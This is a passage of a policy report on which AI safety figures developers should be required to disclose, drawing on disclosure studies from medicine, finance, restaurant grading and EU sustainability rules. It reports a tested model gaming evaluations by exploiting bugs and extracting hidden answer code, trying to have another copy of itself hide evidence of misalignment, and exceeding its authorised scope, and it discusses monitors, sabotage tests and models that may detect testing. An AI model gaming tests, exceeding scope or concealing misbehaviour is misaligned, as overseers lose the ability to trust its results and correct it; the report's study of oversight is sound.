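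*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this behaviour using national data on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older Americans. It found that the report cards led doctors and hospitals to select their patients, but also improved the matching of patients with hospitals. Better matching is a benefit because difficult cases should go to hospitals that are good at treating them. On balance, though, patients used more medical resources and had worse health outcomes, especially the sicker ones. The paper concludes that the report cards made patients and society worse off, at least in the short run.

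The study covered patients at risk of needing heart surgery, including those who never had an operation. A study of surgical patients alone would have missed the people surgeons turned away, so it could have found lower death rates and concluded that care had improved.

An AI developer also has some choice over what goes into a safeguard failure rate. It could leave out the languages in which its filters work worst, or test the version of a model it sells to consumers but not the less restricted version its own staff use. Each published result would be accurate, but readers could spot the selection only if they knew which models, users and kinds of attack the developer had left out.

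### Do readers stop at the summary?

Even an honest headline figure may leave people less informed if they read it instead of the full document. Investment funds are a useful test because American regulators let them give investors a short summary instead of the long legal prospectus. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2011) note in *How Does Simplified Disclosure Affect Individuals' Mutual Fund Choices?* that two-thirds of investors don't read the prospectus before buying.

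In an experiment by Beshears and colleagues, participants chose portfolios of funds using either full prospectuses or summaries. Those with the prospectuses took 31.2 minutes on average and those with the summaries took 22.5, according to the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body. The summaries didn't significantly help people avoid fees or change how confident they felt about their decisions. The researchers found no evidence that the summaries affected which portfolios people chose.

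Participants did badly with both documents. Many chose funds with sales loads (charges for buying or selling a fund) even when they would hold the investment for only a month. If a fund takes 5 per cent of a $10,000 investment at the start, the remaining $9,500 must grow by about 5.3 per cent that month for the investor to break even. Beshears and colleagues calculate that, to justify their choices, people who understood the loads would have had to expect an annualised return 24 percentage points higher than that of the portfolio with the lowest loads. It is much more likely that participants misunderstood or overlooked the charges.

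This is weak evidence that summaries hide information. Participants with the full prospectus chose no better, so the summary apparently saved time without removing anything people would have used. But the result does suggest that a short document isn't enough to make readers understand an important number.

Ordinary readers of AI safety reports might similarly lose little if they saw only a few headline indicators. Regulators, independent researchers and technical staff at large customers do need the detail, and the experiment didn't test anyone like them. They would lose a great deal if developers published only the short version because it satisfied most readers.

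### The dispute over restaurant grades

For years, restaurant hygiene grades were the standard example of a simple headline measure that works. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display letter grades based on hygiene inspections. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that inspection scores rose by about 5 per cent and hospitalisations for food-borne illness fell by 20 per cent compared with the rest of California. If so, the grades improved public health as well as the scores.

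Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, re-examined the evidence using more hospital data and new data on illnesses that doctors must report by law. They concluded that the 20 per cent fall did not hold up. One of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California in the years before grading began. Illness then fell sharply across the region in 1998, including in counties that hadn't changed their grading rules.

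The choice of comparison greatly affects the result. Suppose food poisoning puts 10 in every 100,000 people in hospital each year throughout California. After an outbreak ends, the rate falls to 8 in Los Angeles and the neighbouring counties but stays at 10 in the north. Los Angeles seems to have cut hospitalisations by 20 per cent when compared with the north, but not at all when compared with its neighbours.

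Jin and Leslie (2019) replied in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* that their original conclusion survived further checks. They acknowledged that the decline was pronounced compared with central and northern California but statistically insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. Nearby counties may be a poor comparison group because the Los Angeles rule could also have made their restaurants cleaner, for example if they belonged to the same chains as restaurants in Los Angeles.

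I don't think either side has shown how much grading reduced illness. Ho and colleagues say that a few outbreaks caused the vast majority of hospitalisations, so an ordinary statistical test will often find an effect where there is none. Their improved tests avoid that problem but lack the power to detect even a substantial effect.

Researchers evaluating an AI safety indicator would face the same difficulty in a worse form, because severe AI incidents are rarer than food poisoning.

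Grades can also become less informative over time as more restaurants get an A. *Fudging the Nudge*, an earlier study by Daniel Ho, analysed more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten jurisdictions, with a focus on San Diego and New York. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure policies, reports that Ho found grade inflation in San Diego and significant inconsistencies between inspectors' scores in New York.

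The better evidence for simple headlines comes from San Francisco, where researchers worked with the city and the review site Yelp. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that showing hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 per cent relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only for restaurants with poor scores reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 per cent, and restaurants that received one warning became less likely to receive another. Customers saw this information while choosing where to eat, whereas few readers of an AI company's system card see it while choosing a chatbot.

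### One model with three time horizons

The best-known AI figures measure capability or automation rather than safety. They are useful here because the testers have published enough detail to show how much a result depends on the method.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model can complete in half of its attempts. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is not how long the model can keep running. A model with an 11-hour horizon might need only 20 minutes to finish a task that takes a skilled person 11 hours, or it might fail at the task.

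Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task prohibited. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
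| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

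METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol was not significantly more capable than the best existing models and would not enable fully automated AI research.

Someone who saw only the figure "11.3 hours" would probably have thought Sol unremarkable, since it would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. That reader would have missed METR's most relevant finding for safety, that METR detected a higher rate of cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR cautions that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect this rate.

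The reader would also have missed the conditions of the test. METR focused on the model's capability, not its alignment (whether its behaviour matches what its developers intend). OpenAI had a legal right to block any conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR says OpenAI's review didn't change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

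### One benchmark with two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored either 62.7 or 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. This benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games, all of which people can solve. The games come without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the software that connects a model to the test. In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, including these four.

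| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness affected the score far more than the effort setting did. Astra scored much higher in the Provider Adapter with no extra reasoning than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. The 99.9 per cent run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7 per cent run.

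Both scores are valid, but they measure different things. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions. It uses the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had already argued that the standard set-up understated its models' performance. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports much higher scores for GPT-5.6 Sol after the company turned on similar features.

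The public often saw a misleading comparison. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the widely shared figures were 99.9 per cent for Astra and 7.8 per cent for Sol, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same mistake in its own coverage. On the Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol, still a large improvement, but the mixed comparison made it look almost thirteen times as high.

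ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure whether a model is dangerous or its safeguards work, but developers also need a harness to test for dangerous capabilities, and a bare one could make a model look safer than it is. Readers would struggle to interpret a required figure for hacking ability without knowing which tools and memory the model had, and whether a real attacker could give it better ones.

### Anthropic's automation index

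In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development. The figure comes from a prototype index that uses a scale developed by Epoch AI, a non-profit research group. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which counts as leading, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages.

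The 26 per cent depends on where the raters draw the line between AL3 and AL4. More than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3. If a different reading moved a tenth of that AL3 work up to AL4, the headline figure would rise to about 32 per cent without anyone at Anthropic changing how they worked.

Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings. The ratings may still be right, and no human team could easily read so many records. But a model might consistently overrate or underrate AI's contribution. A new version might also apply the scale differently, so part of a change in the index could come from the rater. This is unlikely to explain most of the recent increase, since the share started at only about 1 per cent. Mint puts it below 1 per cent in February, and The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building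 its next AI models* gives 1 per cent in March.

The index measures how much work Anthropic has delegated to AI, but not how well people supervise that work. The company also published several figures that are closer to safety metrics. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time in August, and every action passed through an automated monitor before it took effect. The monitor analysed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000.

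An impressive headline indicator such as "every action monitored" would not show how many harmful actions the monitor recognised. The reported block rate is about 21,000 per billion decisions. Even if every block were correct, the monitor would have caught about 85 per cent of harmful decisions if there were 25,000 per billion, but only 11 per cent if there were 200,000. The block rate would be the same in both cases, so Anthropic would need a sabotage test, like the one Chan and colleagues propose, to tell them apart.

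A second system reviews what agents have already done and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. People see about 50 of the most serious, or one in every 2,000. Anthropic also said that, in a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of its computing power for AI research and about 12 per cent of the computing power for research done by AI itself. The Business Times notes that these figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

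In this case, Anthropic published the details as well as the headline figure. Both news reports led with Claude's share of the work and gave the monitoring figures further down. A reader who stopped at the headline would have learned that AI was doing more of Anthropic's research, but not how the company was checking it.

### A perfect safety score

OpenAI's launch announcement for Astra included a headline safety figure. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time, compared with 0 per cent for Astra.

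This is more useful than a capability score, because it measures behaviour that has already caused harm. But OpenAI designed the test, ran it and published the result. Readers also need to know how many attempts were made. If Astra had no failures in 100 attempts, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent, or about 30,000 failures in a million similar tasks. A perfect score on one test also does not show how the model would behave on a different kind of task or with different permissions.

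METR warned that it could become more worried if future models showed much less bad behaviour than Sol, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It found it reassuring that Sol's bad behaviour was fairly obvious, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, Sol had already tried to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

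A fall from 48 per cent to zero could mean that Astra stays within its limits, or that it detects when it is being tested. METR says that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't establish whether models are just getting better at evading monitoring, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

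## Which measures do current proposals require, and which do they leave optional?

None of the leading proposals would require every frontier developer to publish a few comparable safety figures while leaving further detail optional. ARI's blueprint comes closest. It requires figures an examiner can check and treats developers' own estimates as supplements, but most of the required figures would go to the government in confidence. The other proposals sort information by audience, grade how well developers report it, or require documents without specifying which figures they must contain.

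### ARI's quarterly filings

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) released its blueprint for federal law on 10 August, soon after several cyber incidents involving AI. The blueprint combines general safety rules with a separate reporting scheme for automated AI research, which AI systems carry out themselves.

Under the general rules, each developer would publish a safety framework covering five risks: chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. It would also publish its test results when it released a model. ARI doesn't prescribe particular tests, but a federal regulator would set and update minimum standards for the frameworks.

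Under the scheme for automated research, quarterly filings would cover four categories and include figures such as the share of computing power used for autonomous work and the share of AI outputs that a person examined. The blueprint implies, but doesn't state, that developers' own estimates are voluntary. If they are, the scheme has a required tier and a voluntary one. ARI limits the public summaries to the safety, evaluation and oversight category because it considers this information less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public than the rest.

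Each filing would also apply ARI's test of meaningful oversight. The test covers whether supervisors can keep up with the volume of AI work, whether people can and do intervene before that work enters the wider research process, whether they have enough information and resources to verify safety, and whether the review rules give them real control over the AI's decisions. Reporting only the review rate could conceal a serious decline in oversight. Suppose five reviewers have 200 hours a week between them and examine 10 per cent of AI outputs. With 1,000 outputs a week, they can spend two hours on each one they examine. With 100,000, they have 72 seconds, but the reported rate is still 10 per cent.

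If automation changed materially between quarterly filings, the developer would have four business days to file a notice with the new figures and any steps its safety framework had triggered. ARI singles out automated research partly because faster research could bring forward every other danger before regulators had updated their standards. ARI also wants evidence on whether AI that improves AI leads to runaway progress or stalls.

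ARI would penalise knowingly false filings and missing records, but not a truthful disclosure by itself. This reduces the incentive to hide bad figures but doesn't remove it, because the regulator could still respond to a filing with an examination or tighter reporting rules.

*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in October on an ARI framework that would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. At the time, a federal task force led by Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers.

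### Fourteen metrics for automated research

ARI names only a few of the figures it wants. Chan and colleagues give a much fuller list and rate how feasible each metric is to collect and how sensitive it would be to disclose.

| | What the company would measure | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scores on tests of AI research skills | High | Low |
| 2 | Results of AI systems, people and mixed teams on the same research tasks | Moderate | Low to moderate |
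| 3 | Share of staged sabotage attempts that its monitoring catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| 4 | Results of tests for misaligned behaviour | High | Low to moderate |
| 5 | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given test score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| 6 | Staff views on how much AI speeds up their work | High | Low |
| 7 | AI's part in high-stakes decisions, from staff surveys | Low to moderate | High |
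| 8 | How researchers divide their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| 9 | Share of AI outputs with defects, by level of review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 10 | Real attempts by AI systems to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| 11 | Number, seniority and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| 12 | How compute is split between training, experiments, internal use and customers | Moderate to high | High |
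| 13 | Compute as a share of research spending | High | Moderate |
| 14 | What AI systems may do, and how much human review each action needs | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

Chan and colleagues rank the measures by the effort they take, separately for three purposes. For comparing progress in safety research with progress in capabilities, companies can most easily start with research tests (1) and staff surveys (6), while controlled comparisons with human teams (2) take much more work. For tracking how far automation has gone, headcount (11), compute use (12) and the compute share of spending (13) are relatively straightforward, and time tracking (8) is somewhat harder.

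For oversight, the paper recommends starting with high-stakes decisions (7), time tracking (8) and permission lists (14). Counting subversion attempts (10) takes more effort, and tracing defects to the level of review (9) takes the most. The paper calls the high-stakes decisions metric one of the most feasible starting points but inconsistently rates its feasibility as low to moderate. Surveying staff is easy, but a company must first define which decisions are high-stakes and how to judge AI's part in them.

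Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals or averages. They name high-stakes decisions (7), subversion attempts (10), compute use (12) and the compute share of spending (13) as promising candidates. Outsiders could roughly check some company figures by using spending data to estimate compute use and sites such as LinkedIn to track hiring trends.

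The staged sabotage test (3) is missing from their recommendations for companies and governments, which focus on metrics they consider relatively neglected. Yet it is the only one of the 14 metrics that directly tests whether a company's monitoring would catch a hostile AI system. Its low feasibility rating is understandable because it requires a sealed-off copy of the company's research environment, but a required tier without it would provide little evidence of how well the safeguards work.

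#### Why one metric isn't enough

Each metric can change for reasons unrelated to automation. If a company spends $8 billion of a $10 billion research budget on compute, the compute share is 80 per cent. If the price of the same compute rises to $12 billion, the share rises to 86 per cent, although AI systems are doing no more of the work. The breakdown of compute use would not change, so a reader who had both figures would avoid a false alarm.

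Other pairs of measures help in the same way. Permission lists show what AI systems are allowed to do, and surveys add what role they play in practice. Companies can use misalignment tests to check whether a model tends to misbehave, and stage sabotage to find out whether they would notice.

Even together, the 14 metrics could miss a turning point. AI might do nearly all of a company's research while people still choose its direction. If AI then took over choosing the direction, progress could speed up dramatically, but the metrics would hardly change. Many of them also measure automation only after it has happened, which may leave little time to respond.

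Chan and colleagues list the 14 metrics as ones that companies could start tracking, but they don't divide them into figures that developers must report and figures they may withhold.

### STREAM's minimum and full credit

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a voluntary standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria cover, for example, how the developer built the test, how hard it tried to draw out the model's ability, how people performed on the same questions and what the developer concluded. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's "minimum" level and one point for meeting its "full credit" level.

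For example, one criterion asks what a test score could prove. Here are three ways a developer could report the same result on a test of laboratory troubleshooting:

| What the report contains | Points |
|---|---:|
| The model scored 58 per cent | 0 |
| The model scored 58 per cent, and a low score is strong evidence that it lacks expert-level skill | 0.5 |
| The model scored 58 per cent. Before the test, the developer decided that a score below 60 per cent, the average for novices, would rule out expert-level skill | 1 |

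STREAM's minimum requirement lets the developer decide what counts as "low" after seeing the result. Full credit requires the actual threshold, a brief justification and a statement of whether the developer set it before or after the test. Because STREAM grades the reporting and not the test, a developer that set the threshold afterwards can still earn the full point if it discloses this, and a report on a badly designed test or a dangerous model could get a perfect score.

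If a test isn't central to the safety assessment, the developer can get full credit on this criterion just by saying so. That is reasonable for minor tests, but it also gives developers a reason to play down tests with unfavorable results. Readers would then have to check whether the remaining tests could support the developer's conclusion.

The total score can also hide which criteria a report omits. If 20 criteria apply to a test, a report that meets the minimum on all of them gets 10 points, and so does a report that earns full credit on 10 and none on the rest. Readers therefore need the score for each criterion. However, STREAM gives developers credit for partial progress, whereas the Core and Comprehensive labels in sustainability reporting did not.

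STREAM's two levels, minimum and full credit, resemble disclosure tiers, but both are voluntary. A legislature could require the minimum and leave full credit optional. Developers could still leave out whole tests, because most of the criteria apply only to the tests that a report includes.

McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to withhold dangerous details if they show those details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and the body confirms this in the published report. Readers then know that details were withheld and that someone outside the company has seen them.

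### Three tiers of audience

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* also covers biological testing. Its three tiers determine who should see each kind of information, but they don't separate required disclosures from optional ones.

The public tier would include the research question, a general description of the methods, the main findings and the study's limitations. Trusted networks, such as government agencies and other developers, would also see detailed methods and full descriptions of the threats. Only the developer and others directly responsible for managing the risk would see training data, private test sets and specific weaknesses in a model. Developers could share a weakness more widely after fixing it or after a set period, such as 12 months.

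Some information can move between tiers depending on the results. If a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold, the developer may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. Some experts want more openness when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because outsiders need to check the claim and the details are less likely to help an attacker.

This makes sense for security, but it leaves the public with the least detail about the most worrying models. Suppose one developer publishes three pages of evidence that its model is low-risk, and another publishes only the words "high risk". Readers would know which model to worry about, but not whether the second developer had overestimated or underestimated the danger.

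STREAM and the Forum disagree over how publicly developers should disclose elicitation, the techniques testers use to draw out a model's full ability. STREAM asks developers to describe these techniques in the public report. The Forum generally limits the details to trusted networks because they could help people misuse a model, though it acknowledges that many experts wanted them to be public.

### Questions about internal use

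Charnock and colleagues list 15 questions about the models that developers use for important internal work, such as writing training code or evaluating other models. The questions cover publicly available models as well as unreleased ones. A definition limited to unreleased models would miss a public model that was helping to build its successor, and whose mistakes could do just as much damage.

Their four priorities include one question from each of their four categories:

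- Capabilities: how do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
- Usage: what share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?
- Safety mitigations: what safeguards are in place?
- Governance: what worrying behaviour does the company monitor, and how will it respond?

Charnock and colleagues chose these questions because they expect the answers to be useful and to place little burden on companies. For several questions, they argue that developers already publish similar information or may have to report it to a regulator. This makes the list realistic but biases it towards information that is easy to give. The priorities omit the question of how the developer has stress-tested its safeguards, so the answers wouldn't show how well those safeguards work.

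Charnock and colleagues list four priorities and 11 further questions, but don't propose making any of them compulsory. Developers would publish a summary and give the sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators. For now, each developer would decide which details are sensitive.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would struggle to verify developers' answers. They think developers have little incentive to mislead because the reports create a record that regulators could later use against them. That argument is stronger for facts that can be checked against records, such as a review rate, than for a description of how models' abilities differ. Charnock and colleagues also cite a 2026 assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, which shows that closer checking is possible.

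### Anthropic's public documents and its draft bill

Anthropic's *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework*, the detailed version of its 2025 proposal, requires documents but no particular metrics. Developers would have to publish a safety framework, a statement that they had complied with it, and a system card. The system card would be due when a developer released a model or gave an existing one a substantial new capability.

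Companies could redact trade secrets, confidential business information and details that would endanger the public or the model's security, but they would have to identify and justify each omission. An attorney general could seek penalties for material violations, though a company would have 30 days to correct a problem. The proposal would not require an outside audit.

The proposal has a single required tier and doesn't define any optional measures. Developers may publish more than it requires, as they may under any disclosure law.

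Anthropic has since proposed stronger checks. It confirmed on 16 October 2026 that it was circulating a draft bill in Congress that would also require independent evaluation, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic propone una legge sulla sicurezza dell'AI* reports that the bill would require safety frameworks, transparency reports on new models and reports of critical incidents to the Commerce Department. Evaluators registered with the department would periodically examine models and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours of completing an evaluation.

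Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* calls this a conflict of interest. The ban on payment by results addresses the most obvious problem, but an evaluator may still be lenient in the hope of being hired again. ARI's blueprint guards against this by passing fees through a fund run by the regulator, limiting how much of an evaluator's revenue can come from one developer, and rotating evaluators.

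### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Required | Supplementary or optional | Who sees it | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARI | Auditable figures on automated research; safety framework; test results | Developers' own estimates | Government sees the research figures; the public sees summaries in one category, frameworks and test results | Research figures quarterly and after material changes; test results at release | Government examiners, possibly joined by accredited private ones |
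| Chan and colleagues | Nothing | All 14 metrics | Depends on the metric; four are candidates for confidential reports | No single schedule | Independent third parties could corroborate results |
| McCaslin and colleagues | Nothing | Both the minimum and full credit | The public; an independent body sees sensitive details | With each model report | Outside readers can grade the reporting |
| Charnock and colleagues | Nothing | Four priority questions and 11 others | The public sees summaries; regulators or trusted evaluators see details | Every 90 days, or sooner after a significant change | No fixed checker |
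| Frontier Model Forum | Nothing | Everything | The public, trusted networks or a few responsible parties | No schedule | No fixed checker |
| Anthropic, 2025 proposal | Safety framework, system card and compliance statement | No defined set | The public, apart from redactions | System card at release or after a substantial new capability | An attorney general can seek penalties |
| Anthropic, 2026 draft bill | Safety framework, transparency reports and incident reports | No defined set | The public sees transparency reports; the Commerce Department receives incident reports | Transparency reports for new models | Registered independent evaluators |

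### Numbers or descriptions

ARI and Anthropic appear to disagree about whether the law should require numbers, mostly because they are discussing different subjects. Anthropic is concerned that tests of dangerous capabilities go out of date quickly. ARI asks for numbers mainly on automated research, where a measure such as the share of compute doesn't go out of date as models improve. For dangerous capabilities, ARI also relies on frameworks and published test results.

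The figures that are easiest to require show how much work AI systems do, but not whether that work is safe. The results that bear most directly on danger are harder to standardise. STREAM would partly solve this by letting developers use different tests but requiring them to explain each one in the same way. Readers still couldn't rank the models by score, but they could see which developer had tested its model more thoroughly.

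### Public or confidential

Confidential filings protect trade secrets and may encourage candour, but they weaken the pressure of public comparison. A developer can't gain customers with a better review rate than its rivals if only the government sees the figures. But a regulator that receives every filing will notice a blank entry and can demand an explanation, which most public readers can't do.

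Industry-wide averages are a compromise that works badly with so few companies. If humans review 60 per cent of AI outputs at four developers and 10 per cent at the fifth, the published average is 50 per cent, and the public can't tell that one company reviews so little. Any developer could also use its own figure to work out the average for the other four, so the method may reveal more to competitors than to the public.

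### Fixed in law or set by a regulator

In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that the government, not AI companies, should set binding safety standards. According to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, Senator Maria Cantwell's framework would similarly have a federal agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, develop the standards, and would require independent audits and disclosure of material risks and serious incidents. Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, by contrast, the law would list the subjects each company's framework must cover, and the company would decide how to address them.

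ARI would have Congress set the broad reporting categories and a regulator set the subcategories, measurement rules and deadlines. The measurement rules matter because the reported share of compute given to autonomous work depends on how "autonomous" is defined, just as Anthropic's 26 per cent figure depended on what counted as "leading".

A regulator could revise that definition as models changed, whereas Congress would have to pass another law. Chan and colleagues expect any set of metrics to need updating, which favours leaving the technical rules to a regulator. But a regulator under political or industry pressure could also weaken them. ARI tries to prevent this by barring the regulator from removing any of the five risk areas or accepting a lower margin of safety. It offers no similar protection for the measurement rules, so a regulator could keep a reporting category while making the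 figure in it much less informative.

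## How heavy is the reporting burden, and what reduces it?

A small required tier can still be expensive, because one safety test can cost more than reporting hundreds of figures taken from existing records. The European Union recently cut the mandatory items in its sustainability reporting standards by more than 60 per cent, but its advisers expected companies' reporting costs to fall by only about a third. The advisers also deleted every voluntary item from their draft because some people had been treating those items as a checklist.

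### What a developer pays for

Running the test can be the largest part of the reporting burden. David Rein's attack on part of Anthropic's monitoring took three weeks, so repeating it every quarter would take 12 weeks of a specialist's time each year and produce four results. If a developer already runs a test for its own purposes, a disclosure rule adds only the work of reporting the result. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) relies on this in its proposal for government databases of frontier models, to which developers would mainly submit information they already had.

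Reporting requires staff to collect records, settle definitions and explain methods. Defining the share of computing power that goes to autonomous systems takes some work, but after that, software can calculate it every quarter. Staff have to rewrite a description of the company's safeguards whenever the safeguards change.

Before a developer publishes its report, lawyers have to check voluntary disclosures as carefully as compulsory ones if either could lead to a claim that the company misled the public. Making a metric optional therefore saves money only for developers that don't report it.

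Publication can also reveal trade secrets or help an attacker. Compliance budgets don't include these risks, and even the developer may struggle to quantify them. Confidential filing reduces the risks, though a regulator's files can leak. Finally, a developer may have to send similar information to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own definitions and deadlines.

The number of figures a rule requires is a poor guide to its reporting burden. Suppose one rule requires 5 measures each quarter, or 20 figures a year, and another requires 40 measures at each of 6 releases, or 240 figures a year. Each figure costs $1,000 to prepare from existing records, except that one of the five quarterly measures needs a staged sabotage test costing $500,000. The first rule would then cost more to comply with than the second, despite requiring far fewer figures.

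| | 5 measures each quarter | 40 measures at 6 releases |
|---|---:|---:|
| Figures a year | 20 | 240 |
| Cost of figures from records | $16,000 | $240,000 |
| Cost of sabotage tests | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Total | $2,016,000 | $240,000 |

The first rule requires a twelfth as many figures but costs more than eight times as much. Running the sabotage test once a year instead of every quarter would save $1.5 million, while dropping the other four measures would save $16,000. A regulator that wants to reduce the burden should look first at how often it requires the expensive tests.

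### Can frontier developers afford it?

Official estimates for other AI rules are of limited help here. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. Those figures can't be used to estimate the cost of testing a frontier model for sabotage, because they were meant for products such as recruitment software and the proposal did not yet contain the rules for general-purpose models.

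Industry's main complaints are about inconsistent laws and inflexible requirements. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary schemes, says companies prefer flexible frameworks that let them make decisions based on their own products and business models. The Trump administration wants a federal law to override state laws, partly to reduce compliance costs. Compulsory outside evaluation has been especially contentious. The first version of New York's RAISE Act required it, but lawmakers removed the requirement after fierce opposition.

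Supporters usually reply that these laws place their heaviest duties on a few very large companies. If a developer needed 20 full-time staff for its reports, at $500,000 each, the $10 million cost would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company just above California's $500 million threshold and 0.05 per cent for one with $20 billion. CSIS also finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice, so companies would do much of this work anyway.

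The reply is more convincing about money than about people. The specialists who can stage a realistic sabotage attempt are often also the ones who could improve the monitoring. If 10 of a company's 100 safety researchers are busy with reports, even a rich company loses a tenth of its safety work until it can hire replacements. That loss is worthwhile if the tests find real weaknesses, but not if the researchers spend their time rewording descriptions.

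### The EU's cuts to sustainability reporting

The EU has recently been cutting back a large disclosure regime, the European Sustainability Reporting Standards. As adopted in 2023, the standards contained 803 mandatory data points (single figures or statements) and 270 voluntary ones. Companies had to report most of the mandatory ones only if they were material, meaning important enough to matter to readers. In early 2025 the European Commission proposed to reduce the burden and asked EFRAG, the association that advises it on reporting, to revise the standards.

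EFRAG received more than 820 submissions, interviewed about 40 companies that had completed their first reports, and obtained an analysis of more than 650 published reports. Companies objected particularly to the detailed descriptions they had to write. According to EFRAG's *Basis for Conclusions for the [Draft] Amended ESRS Exposure Drafts* (2025), respondents thought these requirements created unnecessary work and encouraged generic text. EFRAG therefore cut the required descriptions much more heavily than the required numbers in its July 2025 draft.

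| Data points | 2023 standards | July 2025 draft | Reduction |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mandatory, wholly or partly narrative | 572 | 185 | 68% |
| Mandatory, other | 231 | 162 | 30% |
| Voluntary | 270 | 0 | 100% |
| Total | 1,073 | 347 | 68% |

These counts leave out a few general requirements about policies, actions and targets. EFRAG's final advice, *Draft Simplified ESRS* (2025), raises the cut in mandatory data points to 61 per cent and still omits the voluntary ones. Mondaq's *EFRAG delivers simplified ESRS to EU Commission* (2025) reports that 320 remain.

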